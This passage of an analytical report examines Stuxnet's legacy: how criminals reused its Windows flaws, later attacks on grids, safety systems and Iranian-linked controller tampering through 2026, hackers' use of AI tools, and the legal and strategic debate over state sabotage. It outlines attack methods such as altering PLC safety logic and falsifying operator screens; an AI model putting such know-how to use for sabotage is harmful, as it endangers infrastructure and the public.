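VirusBlokAda did not find the worm because it had spread around the world, as Constantine points out. It found the worm on a faulty computer in Iran. But each additional infection gives the worm another chance to cause a fault that somebody investigates. If every infected computer has the same small chance *p* of leading to discovery, independently of the others, then for *n* computers:

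chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each infected computer has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to the worm's discovery, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 100 infected computers, the overall chance of discovery is about 1%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 40,000 it is 98%.

Only a few people ever took a computer or a USB stick into Natanz, and most of them presumably worked for a small number of firms. Once the worm had reached those firms, each further infection raised the risk of discovery but barely improved the chance of reaching the target. Kaspersky Lab found no sign that the worm ever left the network of either Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed, and the centrifuges broke after that quieter wave of infections.

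The zero-days and stolen certificates that helped Stuxnet cross the air gap also made it look suspicious to any analyst who saw it. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the attack. Most of that disguise was meant to deceive the operators at Natanz, and it did not hide the worm from an antivirus company in Minsk.

Better intelligence would have eased the problem. Attackers who know whose laptop will enter the plant can infect that laptop and keep the worm from spreading elsewhere. They apparently had such a person in 2007, but by 2010 they seem to have known only which companies to try.

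## Did other states and criminals learn from Stuxnet?

By late 2010 anyone who collected malware could get a copy of Stuxnet, and over the next three years analysts published explanations of how most of it worked. Criminals copied its techniques for attacking Windows almost at once, but no known attacker has used its payload against another plant. Stuxnet has only a weak connection to most of the later attacks on power grids, oil companies and hospitals that writers often call its legacy, because the attackers had other models and their own motives.

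Duqu and Flame, two spying programs that researchers found in 2011 and 2012, are evidence of what the states behind Stuxnet and their partners were doing. Both shared code with Stuxnet, and Symantec and Kaspersky Lab concluded that the programs' makers had access to Stuxnet's source code or had worked with its developers. The two programs often appear in lists of Stuxnet's imitators, but they don't show what outsiders learned from it.

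### Criminals reused the Windows flaws

The shortcut flaw was the part of Stuxnet most useful to other attackers because it worked on nearly every Windows computer and required no knowledge of centrifuges. In July 2010, before Microsoft had fixed the flaw, the Slovak security firm ESET found unrelated malware using it, including a program that installed a keylogger. The operators of Sality, a widespread older virus, soon adopted it too. In December, Kaspersky Lab found a criminal rootkit called TDL4 using another of Stuxnet's four zero-days, a flaw in the Windows task scheduler, about a week before Microsoft fixed it.

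Malware kept exploiting the shortcut flaw for years. Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky Lab's products detected files that exploited it more than 50 million times on over 19 million computers, about 190 times the number of computers Symantec had counted with Stuxnet in 2010. A detection means that an antivirus program caught a malicious file, not that an attack succeeded. Kaspersky Lab suspected that many of the files came from neglected servers where old worms kept creating new copies.

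Some criminals knew of this flaw before Stuxnet, since other malware had used it in 2008, but the worm's exposure made its use common. The exposure also led Microsoft to repair the flaw, though a researcher showed in 2015 that the repair was incomplete. Without Stuxnet, far fewer criminals would have used the flaw, though those few might have gone unnoticed for longer. This is the clearest case of others taking something directly from the worm, but what they took had nothing to do with sabotaging machinery.

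### Ukraine's power grid and a Saudi safety system

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. After spending months in the companies' office networks stealing passwords, the hackers logged in to the operators' control software and opened circuit breakers remotely, while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens. They also wrecked the software of devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Power came back within about six hours.

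Almost none of this resembles Stuxnet. People carried out the attack live and needed no special code for the breakers, and the operators knew at once that something was wrong.

The December 2016 attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv was closer to Stuxnet. The attackers used malware called Industroyer or CrashOverride, which could automatically send commands to grid equipment using the equipment's own protocols. The city lost about a fifth of its power for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had wanted to do much more. They also tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment, apparently so that restoring power would damage it, but errors in their code made the attempt fail. Unlike Stuxnet, Industroyer used protocols common to many substations, so an attacker could adapt it to another one.

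In 2017 attackers installed malware called Triton in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted Triconex controllers, separate computers that shut a plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. An attacker who controlled them could have let a dangerous condition continue or shut the plant down at will. That August some of the controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led to the malware's discovery. The US Treasury later tied Triton to a Russian state research institute. Like Stuxnet's valve attack, Triton tampered with a protection system and required close study of the controllers involved.

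In 2016 the security firm FireEye described IRONGATE, the closest copy of Stuxnet's technique. The malware recorded five seconds of normal readings from a simulated Siemens controller and replayed them to the operator while it sent different commands to the process. It may have been an exercise, since Siemens confirmed that it would not work against real Siemens equipment and nobody has linked it to an attack.

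Stuxnet probably persuaded more governments that such attacks could work, and may have helped their hackers get money and staff. But the idea was already public by 2007, when American television showed a test at the Idaho National Laboratory in which researchers wrecked a diesel generator by switching its breakers at the wrong moments. Russia would probably have attacked Ukraine's grid even without Stuxnet. It had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014, and Ukrainian saboteurs had blown up the power lines to Crimea a month before the 2015 blackout. Triton is harder to judge because no outsider has established why Russian hackers would want to endanger a Saudi plant.

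### The tools stolen from the NSA

The costliest attacks that people associate with American cyberweapons used EternalBlue, an NSA tool, and none of Stuxnet's code. The Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue in April 2017, in the same release as the list that named fast16. The tool exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it let an intruder take over a computer across a network without anyone there opening a file. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many organizations had not installed it.

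On 12 May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue and locked files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's National Health Service canceled some 19,000 appointments, and the British government later estimated the service's costs at £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated that worldwide losses could reach $4 billion, while other groups estimated hundreds of millions of dollars.

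NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there using two stolen NSA tools, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords taken from infected computers. It looked like ransomware but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Merck, the American drug company, put its losses at around $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk reported up to $300 million.

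The NSA would have collected tools like EternalBlue for ordinary espionage even if nobody had thought of attacking Natanz. North Korea and Russia would also have found other ways to attack, though probably with malware that spread more slowly. So Stuxnet did not cause these losses. But any estimate of the harm an offensive program can lead to should include them, because an agency that prepares sabotage has to store usable attack tools, and someone may steal them.

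A target can also capture an attacker's tools without a leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had most likely observed an American attack and rebuilt the tools from the network traffic.

### How Iran hit back

Iran's hackers were active before Stuxnet was discovered. After the disputed 2009 election, the government invested in monitoring its opponents online, and that December a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army briefly took over Twitter's home page. Spending seems to have risen sharply after the worm's discovery. In late 2011 the Israeli press reported that Iran planned to spend $1 billion on cyber defense and attack, though nobody outside Iran has confirmed the sum. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader set up a council to direct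 cyberspace policy.

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and replaced files with part of an image of a burning American flag. Oil production continued. Starting that September, hackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic until customers could not log in. A 2016 US indictment charged seven Iranians who worked for companies serving the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force. The indictment listed 46 victims and 176 days of attacks. One of the men had also gained access to the controls of a small dam in New York State, but its gate was disconnected for maintenance at the time.

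The best evidence of motive is an April 2013 NSA briefing, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. According to the briefing, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. The NSA also connected Shamoon to an April 2012 attack that erased computers in Iran's oil industry, and wrote that after that attack Iran "demonstrated a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". So by the NSA's account, Shamoon was modeled on the oil industry attack, not on Stuxnet.

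Other grievances could also explain why Iran attacked banks and Aramco. In 2012 Western governments cut Iranian banks off from the main international payments network and Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, while Saudi Arabia offered to replace the missing supply. Iran would probably have built a cyber force anyway, as most of its rivals did. But the sabotage campaign gave it a reason to hurry and to aim that force at the United States. The evidence linking later attacks to Stuxnet is less direct in every other case.

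### Iranian attacks on controllers

Iran's hackers took longer to reach industrial machinery, and they used an easier method. In November 2023, a month after the war in Gaza began, a group called CyberAv3ngers started breaking into Israeli-made controllers at water utilities and other sites. American agencies say the group is part of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. According to an FBI advisory, the message it left on the screens included the words "Every equipment 'made in Israel' is CyberAv3ngers legal target." The hackers got in with default passwords, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026), and the campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

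By 2026 the attackers were altering how machines worked. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies and updated on 22 July, describes a method with several steps:

1. The hackers found controllers that their owners had connected to the internet and configured badly.
2. They connected with the manufacturer's own programming software and copied the controller's project file, which holds its program.
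3. They changed or deleted parts of the program, including the logic that raises alarms and shuts equipment down in an emergency.
4. They falsified the data on the operators' screens.

At one American site, the attackers loaded a file that left the program's normal functions for downstream equipment intact but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. A few victims suffered interruptions and lost money.

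This comes much closer to Stuxnet than anything Iran had done before. The Natanz attackers also rewrote controllers, suppressed warnings and made operations look normal. But CyberAv3ngers and related hackers did not need to cross an air gap or use zero-days. They could also read the victim's program before changing it, which spared them much of the intelligence work that Stuxnet required. An owner can stop this kind of attack by taking the controller off the internet.

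*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, published on 30 November 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the same change from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls, at water and energy organizations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42 worked with Siemens. According to YAC News, Unit 42 documents no physical damage, and Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products and no rise in the level of attacks.

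The FBI says the hackers pick some of their targets opportunistically, whereas Unit 42, quoted by YAC News, describes "deliberate, long-term pre-positioning". They can both be right, because the group appears to have spent about 18 months preparing rented servers before attacking whatever exposed controllers it could find.

The FBI attributes the recent escalation to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel, a much more immediate cause than Stuxnet in 2010. Iran may have learned early on from Stuxnet that controllers were worth attacking, but by 2026 it was at war and had many other examples to study.

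### The British power plant

In July 2026, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Sunday Telegraph first reported the attack in August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) notes that a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American water utilities at about the same time.

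Iran had a motive for the power plant attack. Britain had let American aircraft fly what it called defensive operations against Iran from British bases, and the Revolutionary Guards had declared any such base a legitimate target (Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). But the British government had not formally attributed the attack to Iran or anyone else (Stan, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, 2026).

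Cybersecurity Dive reports that APT Iran denied on Telegram that Iran was involved. The denial is weak evidence, since the FBI lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers. British officials have not said whether anyone tampered with the plant's controllers. The owner could have shut the plant as a precaution after an attack on its office computers, so the case is not yet evidence that Iran can sabotage a power plant the way Stuxnet sabotaged Natanz.

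### What AI has added

Iranian hackers have used AI for at least two years. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write hacking scripts. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reports that the intelligence firm Recorded Future has since found servers associated with CyberAv3ngers running LiteLLM, a tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface. The firm also found that servers that probably belong to the group exchanged traffic with servers hosting Anthropic's Claude.

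The group or an affiliate probably also carried out the attacks on refrigeration in Europe, which began at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. Recorded Future has not tied those servers to these attacks or established that AI played any part in them. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers work out how to manipulate the equipment.

The NSA (2026) and other agencies warned on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study Siemens controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them. The agencies did not link the hackers to any country.

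AI may do the most to remove the need for specialists. The industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to repeat six months of its research on a make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If six months means roughly 1,000 working hours, the AI was about 2,000 times faster. Claroty already knew what there was to find, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, and understanding the equipment is only part of an attack. Still, the need to understand unfamiliar equipment was one reason Stuxnet was so expensive.

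A test by the security firm Forescout gives a less dramatic picture. Its researchers asked Claude to adapt a working attack from one WAGO controller model to another. According to *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026), the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended by permanently disabling the controller. That result might satisfy an attacker who wanted to stop a pump, but one who wanted to wear out centrifuges for a year without anyone noticing would have failed.

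### The reconstructed source code

In September 2026 an unknown researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, the form of a program that people write and can easily change. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, suggests that the researcher combined AI with decompiled copies of the worm, which software had partly translated back into readable code. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* reports that the publication includes instructions for building the program. The worm runs only on Windows XP or Windows 7, and seeing the payload work also requires the right Siemens software and preferably the hardware.

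In February 2011 the hacker collective Anonymous found a copy of Stuxnet in emails stolen from an American security company, and activists put partly readable, decompiled code online. A Symantec manager told The Guardian at the time that using it in an attack would be possible but would take a lot of work. Nobody is known to have done so in the fifteen years since.

The new version will save time for students, and for defenders who want to test whether their equipment would detect such an attack. It could also help an attacker learn how Stuxnet placed itself between a controller's program and the machinery, though analysts described that method in detail years ago. It would not get an attacker into a modern network, because Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws long ago. The valve attack looks for a centrifuge arrangement that Iran has since changed, and anyone who wanted to attack a refinery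 would have to study it and write a new payload.

### Why comparable attacks stayed rare

Skeptics of the idea that Stuxnet opened an era of cyber sabotage point out that the worm's reusable parts were ordinary Windows tricks and that its distinctive part was useful at only one plant. Jon Lindsay has argued that the need for intelligence and engineering like that behind Stuxnet favors strong states over weak ones, contrary to the popular view that cyberweapons help the weak. The following decade mostly supports the skeptics. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had badly damaged a blast furnace, but it never named the steelworks. The blackouts hackers caused in Ukraine lasted hours, and the Triton malware attack failed. Few other public cases from those years involve serious physical damage.

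The public record may leave out a good deal. Analysts took more than 20 years to explain fast16, and Stuxnet's valve attack could have passed for ordinary equipment failure if the later version had not exposed it. Some states may also be able to attack but be waiting, which a count of attacks would not show. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a conflict.

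The attacks of 2026 weaken the case that cyber sabotage is rare more than the case that it is difficult. They are far more frequent than attacks in the decade after Stuxnet, and some tamper with safety systems. But the hackers have succeeded mainly where owners left controllers open to the internet, and most of the known harm has been outages and spoiled food. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks the war accounts for more of the increase than AI does, because Iranian hackers have "taken the gloves off". If he is right, many of these targets were vulnerable for years, but nobody with the skill to attack them had a strong enough reason to do so.

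## Did Stuxnet make state sabotage acceptable?

Sabotage would count as normal among states if governments did it more often, admitted it more readily, protested less when it happened, or came to treat it as lawful. Governments have done it more since 2010, and protests have been weak from the start. But they still seldom admit to covert sabotage, and neither the United States nor Israel, the two governments blamed for Stuxnet, has argued that it was legal. Both now attack Iran's nuclear program openly, though with bombs and missiles rather than malware.

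### What the UN Charter forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. A state may still use force if the Security Council authorizes it, or in self-defense under Article 51 after an "armed attack". Most governments, and the International Court of Justice, think that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

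In 2009 a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia asked a group of legal experts to work out how these rules apply to computer attacks. They published their conclusions in 2013 as the Tallinn Manual. Under their test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Killing people or destroying objects is enough. For operations that do neither, the experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the attacker intrudes, how measurable the effects are, and whether a state or its military is behind the attack.

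Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force. They split over whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage made it one, unless the attackers could claim self-defense against a coming Iranian attack. The split is a little surprising, because the same experts agreed that, in general, force that destroys property is grave enough to count as an armed attack. Perhaps the doubters thought 1,000 centrifuges were too few in a plant that lost hundreds a year anyway.

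The manual is not law, and the experts state in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the expanded 2017 edition, that it expresses only their own opinions. But some governments have since adopted its approach. According to Schmitt's review of published positions in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*, most states have not said when a cyber operation is a use of force. Those that have, including Australia, Canada and Germany, mostly use the scale-and-effects test. None of the statements Schmitt quotes mentions Stuxnet, but destroying a thousand centrifuges would probably be a use of force under any of them.

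The United States holds that any illegal use of force is an armed attack, so the victim may defend itself by force. Schmitt calls this position unique. On that view, Stuxnet would have given Iran a right to use force against the United States. Iran would still have had to show that force was necessary and proportionate, which is hard once an attack is over. The Tallinn experts agreed that a series of smaller attacks can add up to one armed attack if the same party is behind them. Iran might have counted the worm together with the killings of its scientists, but it would have needed convincing evidence of who was responsible.

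Fast16 is harder to classify because it caused no physical damage. France declared in 2019 that an operation without physical effects may still be a use of force, and gave the example of breaking into military systems to weaken French defenses. Secretly ruining a weapons laboratory's calculations might qualify under that approach. A government that requires physical damage would not consider it a use of force, although the intrusion could still violate the victim's sovereignty.

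### Could Iran's own violations excuse the attack?

International law sometimes lets a state break an obligation to make another state stop breaking one. Lawyers call such steps countermeasures. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, tests whether Stuxnet could qualify and finds several obstacles:

- **A prior violation:** Iran had kept enriching after the Security Council ordered it to stop, so this condition was met. But nobody had conclusively established that it was building a weapon in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
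- **An injured state:** Only a state that the violation specially affects may normally respond. Iran's defiance of the Council did not affect the United States more than other UN members, and Israel had never joined the treaty.
- **Warning:** The injured state should demand compliance, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Roscini concedes that an announcement would defeat the purpose of a covert operation.
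- **Reversibility:** The victim should be able to return to normal afterward, as far as possible. A shattered rotor is hard to reconcile with that.
- **No force:** Countermeasures may not involve the use of force.

If Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, the ban on force is enough to rule it out as a lawful countermeasure. Roscini does credit the attackers for the checks that kept the payload from harming other plants, since a countermeasure must target the state that broke the rules.

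In Roscini's view, self-defense does not justify Stuxnet either, because building a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack; Iran would have had to possess one and be about to use it. The United States and Israel interpret the right of self-defense more broadly. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in collective self-defense with Israel. Neither government has offered any such justification for Stuxnet. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran but had not authorized force.

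### How Iran and other states reacted

Iran denied that the worm had done any harm until 29 November 2010, when President Ahmadinejad admitted that it had (The Washington Times, 2010). On the same day, bombers in Tehran killed the physicist Majid Shahriari and seriously injured another, Fereydoun Abbasi Davani. Within two weeks, Iran complained to the UN about the bombings (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010*, 2010).

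Iran responded to the worm more slowly. In January 2011 an Iranian ambassador boasted that neither sanctions nor viruses could stop enrichment (*Cyber-attack did not affect Iran nuclear programme*, 2011), though Iran's chief nuclear negotiator blamed the United States that month. In June the deputy head of Iran's national security council asked the IAEA to investigate and called the attackers "nuclear terrorists" (Uskowi on Iran, *Iran Calls for IAEA Investigation of Stuxnet Attack*, 2011). In September 2012 Foreign Minister Ali Akbar Salehi urged the UN Security Council to act against states that sabotaged nuclear facilities and killed scientists, without naming the United States or Israel (Capital FM, *Iran demands UN action against killers of nuclear scientists*, 2012). The Council took no action, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution.

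Iran had reasons not to complain forcefully. Doing so would have drawn attention to the damage the worm had done, and calling the sabotage an armed attack would have raised the question of why Iran didn't respond militarily. Roscini points out that Iran called the attack a grave violation of the UN Charter, but its foreign minister avoided the legal language of force.

Most other governments said nothing. The law professor David Fidler argued in 2011 that this silence suggested that states did not think the rules on force applied, and that the major cyber powers wanted a higher threshold so they could use such tools more freely. Roscini replies that states cannot accept a legal claim nobody has made, and no government had admitted to Stuxnet or defended it as lawful. Governments also had other reasons for silence: Iran's neighbors were glad of the delay, the facts were unclear, the Arab Spring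 was taking up attention, and some governments wanted to do the same themselves. Roscini is right that this silence does not amount to legal approval, but an attacker planning a similar operation would care more that nobody had been punished for Stuxnet.

Even legal scholars were slow to respond. Foltz (2012) found that they had hardly discussed whether Stuxnet was a use of force.

### The UN norms of 2015

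In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Israel, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for behavior in cyberspace. One norm says that a state should not use cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law to knowingly damage another state's critical infrastructure or disrupt the services that infrastructure provides to the public.

This norm has gaps as a ban on attacks like Stuxnet, and it sets no penalty for violations. It covers only activity that international law already forbids, so a government that believes its sabotage is lawful can say the norm doesn't apply. Each state also decides which of its own facilities are critical. Iran would presumably include Natanz, but an attacker could answer that a half-secret enrichment plant provides no service to the public.

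On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, and Russian hackers caused the first of the Ukrainian blackouts the same day.

### What states have done since, and who admitted it

| Date | Event | Blamed | Claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Killings of four Iranian scientists | Israel, and by Iran also the United States | Nobody |
| From 2014 | Interference with North Korean missile tests | United States | Nobody |
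| July 2020 | Explosion at Natanz | Israel | An unknown group, the "Homeland Cheetahs" |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Israel | Nobody |
| April 2021 | Blackout at Natanz | Israel | Nobody |
| 2021–2025 | Predatory Sparrow attacks | Israel | The group itself |
| June 2025 | Bombing of Iran's nuclear sites | – | Israel and the United States |
| From February 2026 | War against Iran | – | Israel and the United States |

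Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to attack North Korea's nuclear program with a version of Stuxnet around the time of the Natanz operation, but failed because it could not reach the core machines. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile program in 2014. Many launches failed afterward, including most tests of one intermediate-range missile in 2016. Several missile experts thought hurried testing of an immature design was enough to explain the failures. By July 2017 North Korea had launched an intercontinental missile, so any delay was short.

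According to Capital FM, the United States denied involvement in the four early killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, and Israel refused to comment. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons program, was shot dead in November 2020. Israel did not formally claim responsibility for that killing either. In June 2025, however, the Israeli military publicly named nine nuclear scientists it said it had killed.

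After the July 2020 explosion in the centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Israel's foreign minister said that his country took actions "better left unsaid". Iran responded much more angrily to the April 2021 blackout there than it had to Stuxnet. In a letter to the UN secretary-general the next day, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) called the blackout "nuclear terrorism" and a war crime, and described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. The ministry wrote that Israeli media had all but confirmed Israel's role in the blackout, but it withheld a final judgment on who was responsible. The cause of the blackout is still unclear. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) lists it as a cyber operation, while some press reports described an explosion that destroyed the plant's internal power supply.

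Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a group of hackers opposed to the Iranian government. In October 2021 it disabled the payment system at gas stations across Iran. In June 2022 it attacked three steelmakers and released a video in which workers appear to have left the area before molten metal spills and starts a fire. One of the three was Mobarakeh Steel, through which Stuxnet had probably spread in 2010. During the bombing of June 2025 the group attacked an Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange. Iran blames Israel, and Israeli journalists have hinted at a state connection, but the Israeli government has not claimed the attacks.

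Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Both countries announced their attacks. On 28 February 2026 they attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump declared "major combat operations", according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records another attack on Natanz on 21 March and a ceasefire on 8 April.

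Covert sabotage has become more common, mainly between countries that were already hostile. Aanonsen cites a count of more than fifty publicly known cyber operations between Iran and the United States or Israel by early 2022. Most did no physical damage.

Governments have become somewhat more willing to talk about small cyber operations. In 2020, for example, Trump confirmed that he had approved a 2018 attack on a Russian internet propaganda company. But governments are no more willing than before to admit destructive sabotage, perhaps because an admission helps the victim find out how the attacker got in.

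The greater change is in what the United States will tolerate when another country uses force against a nuclear program. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with an American vote in favor. When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the United States joined in. Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium and its military weakness by 2025 explain this change better than Stuxnet does. Stuxnet may have helped American officials get used to attacking a nuclear plant in peacetime, but there is little direct evidence of that.

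### The case for Stuxnet

Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, compares the worm with the alternatives (air strikes, missiles, sabotage teams or an invasion), which all carried more risk of deaths and escalation. Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran had no captured pilot to show on television. Lewis regrets only that the worm was discovered too soon.

Lewis also denies that the worm set a dangerous precedent. Militaries had been developing cyber weapons since the 1990s, and states decide whether to use them by weighing the benefits against the risk of retaliation. An attacker might cite Stuxnet as an excuse, but would have made the same decision without it.

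Some of Lewis's supporting claims are weak. Lewis says the code cost much less than a single F-16 fighter, but the operation also needed spies and a test plant. Lewis also writes that the United States has never used covert force against a democracy, but in 1953 the CIA helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Many Iranians remember that coup as the start of the conflict.

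Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, argues more carefully from two principles of the law of war. Proportionality requires that the harm from an attack not outweigh whatever prompted it. Stuxnet broke centrifuges and hurt no one, whereas Israel dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on Osirak and killed eleven people. Discrimination requires attackers to spare anyone who is not a legitimate target. Stuxnet infected thousands of uninvolved computers but harmed almost nothing except its target plant. Singer thinks people's judgment of Stuxnet will depend on which of these facts matters more to them.

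Both principles concern how to fight, so they cannot settle whether the attack was justified at all. Singer acknowledges that preventive action against Iran is debatable. The worm killed nobody, but Iranian nuclear scientists were being killed in the same years. If one government directed both the worm and the killings, it is hard to judge the worm separately. No public evidence shows that the same officials approved both, and the American denial covers only the killings.

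### The precedent

Critics worried more about what others would do next than about the attack on Natanz. Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council compared the United States to an arsonist calling for better fire codes. Ralph Langner, quoted by Singer, said that Stuxnet could be considered a textbook case of a just war approach because it killed no one. But he feared that in the long run it had "opened Pandora's box".

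The United States has continued to condemn state cyberattacks since Stuxnet. It has indicted Iranian hackers for attacking banks and Russian hackers for attacking Ukraine's grid, and it has imposed sanctions over the Triton malware. Its allies often join in, though the condemnations may not persuade anyone else.

American officials could try to distinguish Stuxnet from those attacks by arguing that it hit a plant operating in defiance of the Security Council, that it avoided civilian services, and that its code checked for the right target before doing damage. On that argument, Stuxnet would set a fairly narrow precedent. But they can't make the argument in public without acknowledging the operation, so other governments are free to draw a broader lesson.

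Lewis predicted that Stuxnet would not make attacks more likely, which has held up better for physical damage than for cyberattacks in general. Iran's 2012 attacks on American banks were apparently partly retaliation for Stuxnet, but its hackers began tampering with industrial safety systems in the United States only much later, during a war.

### Did sabotage replace war?

Scholars of cyber conflict have often treated Stuxnet as a substitute for bombing. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis call the general idea "pressure release", meaning that a leader who feels compelled to act can choose a cyberattack instead of a military one. This works only if the leader was really considering military force.

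That condition held for Israel in 2008, when Bush turned down its request for help with an air strike. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025, but evidence that emerged later suggests other reasons for most of that restraint. In recordings broadcast in 2015, the former defense minister Ehud Barak said that he and Prime Minister Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012. He said that the head of the military reported in 2010 that his forces weren't ready, two ministers backed out in 2011, and the date in 2012 clashed with a joint exercise with the Americans.

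The sabotage probably strengthened the opponents of a strike. When Meir Dagan retired in January 2011 as head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, he said that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015, partly because of covert measures against its program. Dagan opposed an attack, and ministers who believed his estimate had less reason to hurry. So Stuxnet may have delayed the bombing, but it was one of several influences, and its effect can't be measured separately.

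The American cyberattack of June 2019 is a cleaner test. Iran had shot down an American drone, and Trump called off an air strike. That same day, US Cyber Command attacked Iranian missile control systems. The cyberattack may have replaced the air strike, but Trump said he had canceled the strike because it might kill 150 people, and he could have done so for that reason without any cyber option. If the cyberattack eased tensions, the effect did not last. About six months later, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, and Iran fired missiles at American troops.

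Aanonsen objects to this framing of the question, arguing that no cyber operation is inherently a substitute for force. Scholars and officials made Stuxnet into one by describing it that way, and later leaders planned around the idea. This helps explain why the belief spread on so little evidence, though leaders may still have been right to think the option useful.

Cyberattacks can also accompany bombing. Roscini cites Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, where a cyberattack reportedly disabled the air defenses first. Stuxnet entered Natanz around the same time, so Israel was bombing one nuclear program while sabotaging another with code. Predatory Sparrow attacked Iran's financial sector in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran.

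Later sabotage may have helped cause the 2025 war. In its April 2021 letter, Iran warned that its steps beyond the 2015 nuclear deal would take "a significant upward leap" because of the blackout. It soon began enriching uranium to 60%, and Israel cited Iran's highly enriched uranium when it began bombing. But Iran might have gone to 60% anyway, and Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah in 2024, which made an attack much less dangerous for Israel.

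Sabotage did not prevent the war, whatever delay it achieved. By June 2026 the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026). The two sides signed a memorandum that month but have kept exchanging strikes, according to CFR's *Conflict With Iran*. On 4 December CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

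While the 2015 deal held, Iran's leaders and their opponents both had something to lose from an attack. After the 2021 blackout, Iran accused Israel of trying to wreck the talks on restoring the deal. Those talks later failed. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The previous referral, in February 2006, came around the time Bush approved the sabotage.

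## Could a similar operation stop a rival's AI project?

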